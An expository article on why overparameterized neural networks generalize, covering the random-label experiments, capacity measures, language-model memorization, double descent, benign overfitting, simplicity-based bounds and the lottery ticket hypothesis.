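# Overparameterization and what it implies about what neural network training selects

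## What overparameterization is, and the random-label experiment

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog". Training searches for parameter values that make the outputs match the known answers for a set of examples. Nearly everyone uses some version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for this search. SGD takes a small batch of examples, calculates which way to adjust each parameter to reduce the error on that batch, adjusts them all slightly, and moves on to the next batch. A full pass through the examples is called an epoch, and image networks usually train for many epochs.

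A network is overparameterized when it has more parameters than training examples or, more loosely, when it has enough capacity to fit the training data in many ways. For example, only one straight line passes through two given points, but infinitely many tenth-degree polynomials do, and they differ elsewhere. The image classifiers of the 2010s were heavily overparameterized and still classified new images well. Statistics courses had long taught students to avoid such flexible models because they would fit the noise in the data as closely as the signal.

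Why they did is still partly unsettled, and the question also matters outside statistics. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, worry about a system that behaves well on every training example and badly afterwards. If many different networks fit the same examples, something else in the training procedure determines which one a developer gets. Many arguments about dangerous AI depend on which kinds of network that other factor favours.

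A model's training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong. Its true error is the probability that it gets a fresh example from the same source wrong. Nobody can compute the true error, so researchers set some examples aside and report the model's error on those, which is called the test error. The generalization gap is the model's error on new data minus its training error. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method produce one solution rather than another when both fit the training data equally well.

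### Why statisticians expected such networks to fail

If a model is chosen before anyone looks at the data, its training error is a fair estimate of its true error, much as a random poll is a fair estimate of a vote. This no longer holds when a learning algorithm uses the data to choose the model, because with enough candidates, one will match the examples by luck.

The classical remedy is a guarantee that covers all the candidates at once. Write H for the class of models the algorithm can choose from (for a neural network, every function that some setting of the weights produces), L_S(h) for the training error of a model h, and L_D(h) for its true error. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, give the standard condition, uniform convergence. For any tolerance ε and any failure probability δ, a large enough sample must ensure that

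P( |L_S(h) − L_D(h)| ≤ ε for every h in H ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Where this holds, low training error implies low true error whichever model the algorithm returns. For problems with two labels, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis showed in 1971 that it holds exactly when the class has finite VC dimension, their measure of capacity. A class shatters a set of points if its models can produce every possible labelling of those points, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Straight lines in the plane can split three points in all eight ways, unless the points lie on one line, but they fail on some labelling of any four points, so their VC dimension is 3. The guarantee is tighter when the VC dimension is smaller relative to the sample size.

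Rademacher complexity is a second measure, and it comes closer to something one could try on a real network. Take the n training inputs x₁, …, xₙ, throw away their labels, and flip a fair coin for each, so that σᵢ is +1 or −1. Find the model in H, with outputs between −1 and +1, that agrees best with the flips. Then average that best agreement over all possible flips:

R(H) = E_σ max_{h in H} (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ)

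R(H) is near 0 for a class that cannot fit random labels and 1 for a class that can fit every possible labeling. For two labels, the usual theorem bounds the true error by the sum of the training error, R(H), and a term that shrinks as n grows. When R(H) = 1, this bound is at least 100%, so it guarantees nothing about the true error.

### Random labels on real images

In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues ran roughly this test on working networks. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Their main network, a reduced version of Google's Inception image classifier, had 1,649,402 parameters, or about 33 per training image.

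On the true labels, the network reached 100% training accuracy and 89.05% test accuracy when trained with data augmentation (here, random cropping of the images) and weight decay, a penalty that keeps the parameters small. With neither, test accuracy was still 85.75%. The researchers then replaced every training label with a random one, so that a dog might be labeled "airplane", and trained again with the same settings. The labels no longer had any relation to the images, but the network still reached 100% training accuracy. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, which is chance level.

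| Network | Parameters per training image | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 33 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 28 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 35 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 24 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

These runs used no data augmentation or weight decay. The four networks are similar in size and can all fit random labels almost perfectly. Trained on true labels, however, their test accuracy ranges from about 50% to about 86%, so neither the number of parameters nor the ability to memorize explains the difference.

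Training took only a small constant factor longer on random labels than on true ones. The networks also fitted images of random pixels, and started converging on those faster than on real photographs with random labels. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only a fraction of the labels, the networks still fitted every training example, and test error rose steadily with that fraction, up to 90%, the error rate of random guessing. So a network could learn from the remaining correct labels while memorizing the wrong ones. On ImageNet, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, a full-size Inception reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without retuning.

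They also proved that none of this takes an exotic network. For any n distinct inputs with d numbers each, a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d parameters can produce any n outputs whatsoever. The construction is short:

1. Use d parameters to project every input onto a line, choosing the direction so that no two inputs land on the same spot. Order them from left to right.
2. Give the network n hidden units. Each outputs zero up to its own threshold and rises in a straight line beyond it. Place one threshold just before each projected input (n parameters).
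3. The first input now activates only the first unit, the second input the first two, and so on. Set the first unit's output weight to get the first answer right, then the second unit's weight to correct what remains on the second input, and continue to the end (n more parameters).

For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours and each class coded as a number, 2n + d is 102,352. The small Inception has sixteen times as many parameters.

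### What the experiment rules out and what it leaves open

The two Inception runs share an architecture, a set of images and a training algorithm. Any measure that depends only on those takes the same value in both. But the generalization gap is about 14 percentage points in one run and about 90 in the other, so no such measure can explain why the first is small. This rules out VC dimension and Rademacher complexity as explanations here, since a class that fits random labels has R(H) close to 1. It also rules out uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one example can change a training algorithm's output, because it does not depend on the labels either.

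SGD found the networks that fit noise while running with its ordinary settings. This evidence answers the objection that the class of all possible weight settings is the wrong thing to measure because SGD may reach only a well-behaved subset of it. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) call the size of that subset the effective capacity in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, an updated version of the paper.

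Explicit regularization, meaning deliberate additions such as weight decay that push training towards simpler models, explains generalization somewhat better. Removing all of it lowered the ImageNet network's test accuracy by 18 points, from 77.84% to 59.80%. That is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, so the network can generalize without explicit regularization. Regularization is also not enough to prevent memorization. With weight decay at its usual strength, most of the networks still fitted random CIFAR-10 labels, though AlexNet failed to converge.

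Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, described what training performance might reveal about test performance as "nothing at all". This is right for a guarantee that must cover every possible labelling, but an explanation can still use the actual labels or the particular network that training found. The obvious candidate is inductive bias, meaning that SGD and the architecture together may favour, among the many networks that fit, ones that suit real photographs. Zhang and colleagues could identify the preference for linear models, where SGD started from zero finds the minimum-norm solution (the fitting one whose squared parameters have the smallest sum), but not for deep networks. Their 2021 survey lists tighter bounds, studies of SGD's implicit preferences and work on double descent (test error that falls, rises and falls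 again as models grow), and concludes that a full mathematical account "remains challenging".

### Why counting parameters misleads

The definition of overparameterization compares two counts, and the first of them is a bad guide to capacity. A textbook example needs only one parameter. Let a model label the number x as + when sin(ax) is positive and − when it is negative, where a is the only thing training can adjust. Take the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, as many as you like, and assign the labels in any pattern. Then set

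a = π (1 + the sum of 10ⁱ over every position i that should get a −).

For the pattern +, −, + this gives a = 101π. The three values of ax are then 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π, whose sines are positive, negative and positive. The method works for any number of points, so the family shatters sets of every size and its VC dimension is infinite.

The opposite failure is just as easy to build. A model that multiplies x by a thousand separate parameters in a row can still represent only straight lines through the origin, which a single parameter could represent equally well.

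The sine trick works because it packs the labels into the digits of the parameter a, one digit per point, and a real number has unlimited digits. But a parameter stored in a computer has only 16 or 32 bits. The number of bits of training data a network can hold is therefore a better measure of its capacity than its number of parameters.

### Are today's language models overparameterized?

A language model trains by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, so each token serves as one training example. The large models of 2025 and 2026 are not overparameterized by that count. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that the 7-billion-parameter model trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in its main stage, or about 850 per parameter. The 32-billion-parameter model stopped at 5.5 trillion, or about 170 per parameter.

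The ratio of training tokens to parameters is less clear for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a fraction of its parameters on each token. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it trained its Pro model on 33 trillion tokens. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. That is about 21 training tokens per parameter, or about 670 per active parameter.

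In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) directly measured how many bits of data a model can memorize. They trained small transformers, the architecture behind nearly all language models, on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704. Random tokens have no pattern to generalize from, so if the data can be encoded in fewer bits with the trained model's help, the saving must come from memorization. As the dataset grew, the total memorized rose until it reached a ceiling, which increased smoothly with model size at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added bits did not store memorized data.

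At 3.6 bits per parameter, Olmo's 7 billion parameters can store about 25 billion bits. If we conservatively assume that each training token carries just one bit that general knowledge of language cannot supply, the training text contains about 235 times as many of these bits as the model can store. The same calculation gives a factor of about six for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, if the 3.6-bit figure applies to mixture-of-experts models, which Morris and colleagues did not test. The figure varies with the setting: *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) used a similar method on tiny transformers with random labels and got 0.785 bits per parameter. A lower figure strengthens the conclusion that these models cannot fit their pretraining data exactly.

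The random-label puzzle does not carry over to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, for a second reason. Olmo 3's schedule made at most one pass over the data. In a single pass every batch is new to the model, so the error on it is already an error on unseen data, and there is hardly any gap between training and test error to explain. However, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that developers, including Olmo's, now repeat their best material within the mixture, so the model sees some text more than once.

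Developers will probably repeat training data more, because compute is growing faster than the supply of text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year and the supply of web text by 3%. They simulated the shortage by training models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens, so the largest had seven parameters per token. With standard settings, too many epochs made the loss on new text rise, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one of 600 million. When they raised weight decay to about 30 times the usual value, larger models again did better than smaller ones.

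Lovelace and colleagues put the damage into a formula. In its simplest form, repetition adds a penalty

P · R · N / U

to the loss, where N is the number of parameters, U the number of unique tokens, R the number of extra passes and P a fitted constant. Ten times the usual weight decay cut the constant by about 70%. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, likewise found that the cost of scarce data grows with model size. All of this comes from small models, about two billion parameters at most.

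These results are in tension with the finding that image networks generalize without explicit regularization. Part of the difference is probably in how performance was measured. Zhang and colleagues counted right and wrong answers, while the language studies score the probability a model gives to the correct token. That score heavily penalizes confident mistakes, and a network that has memorized its data tends to be confident.

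Post-training, the later stage where developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave as they want, uses far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts it at 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 family, under 1% of the pretraining text. For the 32-billion-parameter model, that is 1.4 tokens per parameter. At one bit per token, the model's memory could hold more than twice this much data. If a company fine-tunes the same model on five million tokens of its own, the model has more than 6,000 parameters per token.

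Many users fine-tune only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters, and leave the original model frozen. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports that even an adapter on one 1.5-billion-parameter model can memorize at least 2.00 bits per adapter parameter. At that rate, ten million adapter parameters could store about 28,000 of the 704-bit random sequences. So the classical worry about overparameterization applies to modern language models, but mainly in fine-tuning, the stage that shapes their behavior.

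A network with enough capacity to memorize its training data will not necessarily do so. Song and Ye trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number, showing them half of all possible problems. They also timed how long each network took to memorize an equal quantity of random labels. Memorization took longer when the data filled more of the network's capacity, rising from about 37 epochs at a tenth of capacity to about 3,100 at half, by their fitted curve. The time needed to learn the division rule varied less with network size. Large networks memorized the answers first and learned the rule later, a delay known as grokking. Smaller networks, including some with more than enough capacity to store every answer, learned the rule without this delay.

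## Why a model that fits noisy data exactly can still predict well

Zhang and colleagues trained networks on data in which some labels were wrong. The networks memorized the wrong labels but still learned from the correct ones. Linear regression can do the same, and its mathematics is simple enough to follow in full.

Linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each feature of an input by a weight and adding up the results. Write the n training inputs as the rows of a matrix X and their labels as a vector y. The weights w fit every example when Xw = y. With more features than examples, infinitely many choices of w do so. Gradient descent (SGD with all the examples in every batch), started from zero, finds the minimum-norm solution:

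w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

The argument is short, and Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Double Descent Demystified*, sketch a version of it:

1. Every step of gradient descent adds some combination of the training inputs to w. Starting from zero, w therefore always has the form Xᵀa, where a is a list of n numbers.
2. When w fits the data, XXᵀa = y, so a = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y.
3. Any other fitting solution is w + v, where Xv = 0. This v is at right angles to every training input and so to w. The squared norm of w + v is then ‖w‖² + ‖v‖², which is larger than ‖w‖².

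In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) writes the formula with the inverse of XᵀX, which does not exist when there are more features than examples. If training starts from nonzero weights, it ends at the solution that fits the data and is nearest to those weights, so the preference for small weights comes partly from the starting point.

### Why error peaks and then falls

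Suppose the true answer is always 0, and the only training example has the label 1 because of noise. The model multiplies a single feature by a weight. The feature is usually about 1 in size, but it is 0.1 for this example, so the weight must be 10 to fit the label. The model then predicts 10 instead of 0 for a new input whose feature is 1.

If we add two features that both equal 1 for the training example, the minimum-norm solution becomes about (0.05, 0.50, 0.50). It still outputs exactly 1 on the training example, but its norm drops from 10 to about 0.71. If the features of new inputs vary independently around zero with a mean square of 1, the average squared error equals the squared norm of the weights, so the error falls from 100 to about 0.5. With a hundred extra features instead of two, it would be about 0.01.

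For any number of examples, label noise e changes the prediction for a new input x by

Σᵣ (1/sᵣ) (x · vᵣ) (uᵣ · e)

Here vᵣ is a direction in feature space, the singular value sᵣ measures how much the training inputs vary along it, and uᵣ · e is the part of the noise that lines up with that variation. In the example, s is 0.1 with one feature and 1.42 with three. If the training inputs barely vary along a direction, the model needs a very large weight there to fit the noise, which can cause large errors on new inputs.

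Directions along which the training data vary little are most likely at the interpolation threshold, where the number of features equals the number of examples. There, the last example is the only source of information about the one direction the others don't cover, and it usually has only a small component along that direction. Such directions are less likely with far fewer features, because many examples cover each direction, and with far more features, because each example has plenty of room to differ from the rest.

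Extra features can also add error, because the model gives zero weight to every direction that no training input covers and so misses any signal there. Error therefore often falls a second time, but not necessarily below its first minimum.

### Double descent

Wilson traces the peak to physicists' work in 1989. It became widely known when Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named the whole curve double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). They trained two-layer networks with a frozen random first layer on 10,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. As they added features, test error fell, rose to a peak at 10,000 features, and then fell below its earlier minimum. At the peak, the model could not classify at all, and the norm of its weights was largest.

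Belkin and colleagues found similar curves for random forests, which average many decision trees, and for networks with one hidden layer. When they trained such a network on 4,000 images of digits, its test error peaked at 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. This is the number of images multiplied by the network's ten outputs. By this rule, a network would need about a billion parameters to fit ImageNet. The rule overestimates what deep classifiers generally need, since Inception fitted 95% of random ImageNet labels with far fewer parameters. Belkin and colleagues trained their models to match exact output values, whereas a classifier only has to give the right class the highest score.

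In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) studied double descent in modern networks. They defined a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no error. They hypothesized that test error can rise when this number is close to the number of training examples. Changing the model size, training time or dataset size can bring a network to that point.

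| Data | Network | Wrong labels | Peak as model grows | Peak as training continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | none | no, a plateau | no |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 10–20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ResNet | none | yes | no |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 10–20% | yes | yes |
| Translation | transformer | none | yes | no |

ResNets are deep image networks with shortcut connections between layers. When large ResNets were trained on noisy labels, their test error fell, rose and fell again during a single training run. Medium-sized ones, which could only just fit the data, did best when training stopped early. Some transformers translated worse when trained on 18,000 sentences than on 4,000, because they could only just fit the larger dataset.

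*Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (Kubo, Uda and Iida, 2026) reports how networks learned correct and wrong labels when trained on CIFAR-10 with 30% of labels wrong. A seven-layer network learned only the correctly labeled images for about the first 100 epochs. It then learned the wrong labels too, and its test loss rose until about epoch 7,000. After that, the test loss fell even though the network still fitted the wrong labels. Networks with three and five layers fitted the data equally well, but their test loss did not fall a second time, so fitting the noise is not enough to cause the second fall.

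The peak is easy to remove. Developers often stop training when error on held-out data stops improving, and Nakkiran and colleagues usually saw no peak when they stopped at the best moment, except with ResNets on CIFAR-100 with correct labels. Regularization also works. Ridge regression adds a penalty τ‖w‖² to the training error, and in the one-feature example a τ of 0.1 reduces the weight from 10 to 0.91. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat, Kakade and Ma, 2021) proves that the best-tuned ridge penalty eliminates the peak in certain linear models. Double descent is therefore a pattern in unregularized training, and a developer who tunes training well may never see it.

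Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, object that in several non-neural methods the second descent comes from how researchers count parameters. For random forests, Belkin and colleagues increased the parameter count first by adding leaves to a tree until it fitted the data, and then by adding more trees. But averaging more trees makes predictions smoother. When Curth and colleagues used the effective number of parameters instead, the results followed the classical U-shaped curve. They did not study deep networks, but Wilson presents a similar measurement for a ResNet, in which the number of weight directions determined by the data rises up to the threshold and then falls along with test loss. The peak is real, but a model beyond it has more parameters without being more complex in every sense.

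### When fitting noise is harmless

Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler worked out in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2020) when the minimum-norm solution predicts almost as well as possible despite fitting noise. Their theorem assumes that the truth is linear plus noise and that the inputs are well-behaved random vectors. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. Set aside the k largest, and define two effective ranks for the rest:

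rₖ = (Σᵢ﹥ₖ λᵢ) / λₖ₊₁

Rₖ = (Σᵢ﹥ₖ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ﹥ₖ λᵢ²

If m directions remain and their variances are equal, both ranks are m. If a few directions dominate, both are smaller. Let k\* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least n times a fixed constant. Up to constant factors, noise of variance σ² then adds

σ² ( k\*/n + n/R_k\* )

to the expected squared error. Overfitting is benign if three ratios shrink to zero as the data grow:

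- r₀/n, so that total variance stays small relative to the data and the model does not lose the signal
- k\*/n, so that only a few strong directions need estimating
- n/R_k\*, so that the remaining weak directions far outnumber the examples and can absorb the noise

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, and their inputs have ten directions of variance 1 that carry the signal and a million directions of variance 0.00001 that carry none. Then k\* is 10 and R_k\* is a million, so the noise adds about 0.011σ² to the error. Each training input has a nearly unique pattern in the million weak directions. The model uses that pattern to fit the noise in the input's label, which has little effect on predictions for new inputs because they hardly share the pattern. On the ten strong directions, the solution is almost the same as ridge regression with τ = 10, which shrinks the weights by about 1%.

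A model that fits noisy data exactly can still predict badly even if it has many parameters. If all directions have equal variance and greatly outnumber the examples, r₀/n is large and the model predicts close to zero everywhere. If the variances decline as a power law, with λᵢ proportional to i⁻ᵃ and a above 1, k\* grows in proportion to n and the error caused by noise does not shrink to zero as n grows.

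*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes for a model that fits noisy data exactly. Overfitting is benign if the model is right almost everywhere except at the noisy points, tempered if it is roughly right but the noise clearly worsens its predictions, and catastrophic if its predictions are wrong everywhere, as at the peak of double descent.

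Real networks mostly show tempered overfitting. In the corrupted-label experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the true class remained the most likely label for an image even when half the labels were random. A benign learner with enough data would have kept its accuracy on correctly labeled test images, but the accuracy of these networks fell steadily. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, who introduced the three-way distinction in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022), also classed neural networks as tempered. Kubo and colleagues call the final state of their seven-layer network benign, but they mean that it recovered strongly, not that its predictions were near-optimal.

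### Wilson's case that nothing here is mysterious

In all these examples, an inductive bias selects among the solutions that fit the data. Wilson calls such a bias soft, because it leaves the model able to represent almost anything. One example is a degree-150 polynomial whose coefficients are penalized, with the penalty doubling at each higher degree. It fits smooth data mainly with low-degree terms, but it can fit pure noise perfectly. Wilson argues that random-label fitting gives us no more reason to rethink generalization than this polynomial does.

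Wilson also offers a guarantee from textbook theory, the countable-hypothesis bound. Before seeing the data, give every possible model h a prior probability P(h), with the total at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

where L_D is the true error and L_S the training error, both between 0 and 1. The proof gives each model its own margin of error, chosen so that its chance of exceeding that margin is at most P(h)δ. These chances add up to at most δ.

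This becomes a statement about simplicity if we fix a code in advance and set P(h) to 2 to the power −C, where C is the model's description length in bits. A network that fits all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and compresses to 1,000 bytes then has a true error of at most 24%, with 95% confidence. A network that fits random labels typically needs at least 166,000 bits, because its description must contain the labels, so its bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The bound therefore distinguishes real labels from random ones, which VC dimension and Rademacher complexity could not do.

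Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues (2022) bounded the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters at 16.6%, again with at least 95% confidence. The bound is impressively tight, but what it shows depends on the prior. Researchers can validly fit a prior to part of the training data and calculate the bound on the rest, but much of the learning then happens before the bound applies. Wilson does not say whether the 16.6% bound used such a prior.

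Wilson argues that after training, larger networks can be compressed to take less memory than smaller ones. The most direct evidence comes from Lotfi and colleagues, who found that during the second descent, larger networks had similar training error but compressed further. Wilson also cites findings that larger networks have lower effective dimension and that larger language models generate simpler sequences, but this evidence is weaker because neither finding measures the size of the compressed network. Morris and colleagues found that storage capacity grows with parameter count, which is consistent with Wilson's argument because a network need not use all its capacity.

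Wilson doubts that SGD is the main source of the preference for simple solutions. In experiments Wilson cites, researchers drew random weights until a set fit the data, and these networks generalized competitively with trained ones. Wilson attributes this to simple solutions occupying most of the volume of weight settings that fit the data.

### Whether simplicity explains good prediction

Belkin and colleagues describe choosing the smoothest function that fits the data as a form of Occam's razor, and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger later built on this reading of double descent. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the word "simple" has changed meaning. Classical theorems connect good generalization to the simplicity of a class of models, but the new explanations rely on the simplicity of one trained model. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects this kind of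 simplicity to good prediction.

| Meaning of "simple" | What it describes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Low capacity | a class of models | which models the class contains |
| Small norm | one setting of the weights | how the features are scaled |
| Smoothness | one function | the chosen measure of smoothness |
| Short description length | one function or network | the chosen code |
| Flatness (training error changes little when the weights do) | one setting of the weights | how the parameters are written |

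The three-feature example shows how arbitrary a norm can be. The minimum-norm solution barely used the feature with the value 0.1. If someone had recorded that feature in units a thousand times smaller, its value would have been 100, and the solution would have relied on it almost entirely. Lavie and colleagues found the same dependence on scale when they fitted polynomials. Beyond the interpolation threshold, the scaling of the terms mattered, but the number of terms hardly did.

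Belkin and colleagues do prove a theorem about the norm of an individual function. If a target function h\* generates noiseless labels, then with high probability every function h that fits them satisfies, at all points x in the region that the data come from,

|h(x) − h\*(x)| < A · exp(−B (n/log n)^(1/d)) · (‖h\*‖ + ‖h‖)

where d is the number of input dimensions and A and B are constants. A smaller ‖h‖ gives a tighter bound, but the bound is useful only if the target also has a small norm, which is an assumption about the world. It is also very weak for images. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, going from 100 examples to 60,000 raises the term (n/log n)^(1/d) from 1.004 to only 1.011.

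Wilson's bound is harder to dismiss because it assumes nothing about the target. But its guarantee comes from naming the function in advance, not from the function's simplicity. Suppose someone picks a jagged, random-looking function before seeing any data and gives it a prior probability of one half. If that function then fits 50,000 labels, the bound puts its true error below 1%. Short descriptions help only because there are few of them, at most 2 to the power C of length C. This is again a fact about a class, and Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the bound is essentially a classical method of trading fit against the complexity of classes.

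Wilson responds to the arbitrariness of codes by arguing that switching programming languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most the length of a translation program, typically kilobytes at most. This difference is negligible for a language model trained on terabytes of text, but not for CIFAR-10. In the simple form of the bound, a guarantee of 16.6% requires a description of about 500 bytes, and a 1,000-byte translator would raise the guarantee to 29%.

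The bound therefore answers part of the objection. Anyone who can compress a trained network using a code fixed beforehand gets a valid guarantee for that network. But the bound does not explain why such a compressible network exists for real photographs, or why training finds it. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider whether the world is simple, whether people build datasets that contain simple patterns, or whether the preference for simplicity merely suits certain domains. Teney and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, provide some direct support for the last possibility. They argue that the simplicity bias of standard networks is close to ideal for classifying images but inadequate for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.

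## The lottery ticket hypothesis and what a network contains before training

Training may find networks that compress well because a large network contains a good small one before training starts. Researchers already knew that they could delete, or prune, more than 90% of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy. But if they gave the surviving connections new random weights and trained again, accuracy fell. Frankle and Carbin found in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) that the small network trained well if they reset its weights to their values from before training.

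Their hypothesis is that a dense network with random starting weights contains a subnetwork that, trained alone from those same starting weights, matches the full network's test accuracy in at most as many training steps. They call such a subnetwork a winning ticket. Let θ₀ be the starting weights and m a mask, a list with a 1 for every weight that stays and a 0 for every weight that goes. Suppose the full network reaches its lowest loss on held-out data at step j, with test accuracy a. The subnetwork, starting from m ⊙ θ₀ (the starting weights with the deleted ones set to zero), does so at step j′ with test accuracy a′. According to the hypothesis, some mask exists for which

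j′ ≤ j, a′ ≥ a and ‖m‖₀ ≪ |θ|

where ‖m‖₀ is the number of weights that stay and |θ| the number in the full network.

### Finding a winning ticket

Frankle and Carbin found tickets by iterative pruning:

1. Give the network random weights and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. In each layer, delete the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their values in the copy.
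5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the network is small enough.

Pruning 20% of the remaining weights each round leaves a fraction 0.8ⁿ after n rounds, which is 51.2% after three rounds, 21.0% after seven and 3.5% after fifteen. The percentages are slightly higher for the 266,200-weight MNIST network in "The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" because its small output layer loses only 10% of its remaining weights per round.

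| Rounds | Weights left | Share left | Compared with the full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 136,500 | 51.3% | learns faster, higher test accuracy |
| 7 | 56,100 | 21.1% | reaches its lowest held-out loss 38% sooner |
| 9 | 36,000 | 13.5% | test accuracy more than 0.3 points higher |
| 15 | 9,500 | 3.6% | about the same speed and accuracy |

"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis: Finding Sparse, Trainable Neural Networks" reports pruning three convolutional networks, with 1.7 to 4.3 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. The best tickets beat the full networks by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points in test accuracy, and tickets stayed ahead as long as more than 2% of the weights remained.

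The control experiment kept each ticket's mask but drew new random starting weights. On MNIST, with 21% of the weights left, the original ticket reached its lowest held-out loss 2.51 times as fast as the redrawn one and was half a percentage point more accurate, so the starting values matter. The pattern of connections also has some value by itself, since two of the CIFAR-10 networks kept or improved their accuracy with new starting weights after moderate pruning.

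The 3.6% ticket has about one weight for every six MNIST training images, and it still fits nearly all of them. So a network doesn't need to be overparameterized to represent a good solution to this problem, though the extra weights may help training find one. Frankle and Carbin conjecture that SGD finds and trains a well-initialized subset of the weights, and that large networks are easier to train because they contain more candidate subsets. They call this conjecture untested, and their procedure doesn't test it because they have to train the full network before they know which weights to keep.

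Evan Hubinger has speculated that winning tickets also explain double descent. A larger network contains more candidate tickets, so training might find a better one. This can't be the general explanation, because double descent also occurs in linear regression, where the minimum-norm solution spreads its weight over many features instead of concentrating it on a few.

### Larger networks need some training first

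With standard learning rates, iterative pruning found no winning tickets in two deeper CIFAR-10 networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19. With 2.2% of its weights remaining, the pruned VGG-19 reached 90.0% accuracy, while a randomly chosen subnetwork of the same size reached 90.2%. Frankle and Carbin could find winning tickets in these networks only by changing the learning rate schedule.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, fixed this by resetting the surviving weights to their values from slightly after the start of training, which they call rewinding. Step 100 of 112,000 was late enough for VGG-19, and step 500 of 30,000 was late enough for ResNet-18. On ImageNet, rewinding to a point 4.4% of the way through training let them remove 70% of a ResNet-50's weights without losing accuracy. They restated the hypothesis so that the ticket starts from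 the weights at some early step k instead of from θ₀.

To find out why this helps, they trained the same subnetwork twice with the data in different orders and measured how far apart the final weights were. When pruning failed, the two copies ended about as far apart as two copies of a random subnetwork. Rewinding by a few hundred steps brought them much closer together and raised accuracy. Their later paper, *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), showed that after enough early training, copies that see the data in different orders reach the same minimum, in the sense that error stays low all along the straight line between their weights.

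For larger networks, then, this evidence is about networks that have already trained briefly, not randomly initialized ones. Tickets may still exist before training, but iterative pruning does not find them there.

In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) studied networks small enough that they could identify the features each one learned. The winning tickets started close to the features the trained network would later use. When they retrained a ticket, the same feature often appeared in a different part of the network, so a ticket may not preserve a particular set of weights.

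### Subnetworks that need no training

A winning ticket must still be trained, whereas the strong lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that already performs well with its weights unchanged. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) gave every weight a score and kept only the highest-scoring weights in each layer, using SGD to adjust the scores but not the weights. In a random Wide ResNet-50, they found a subnetwork that was smaller than a trained ResNet-34 and matched its performance on ImageNet.

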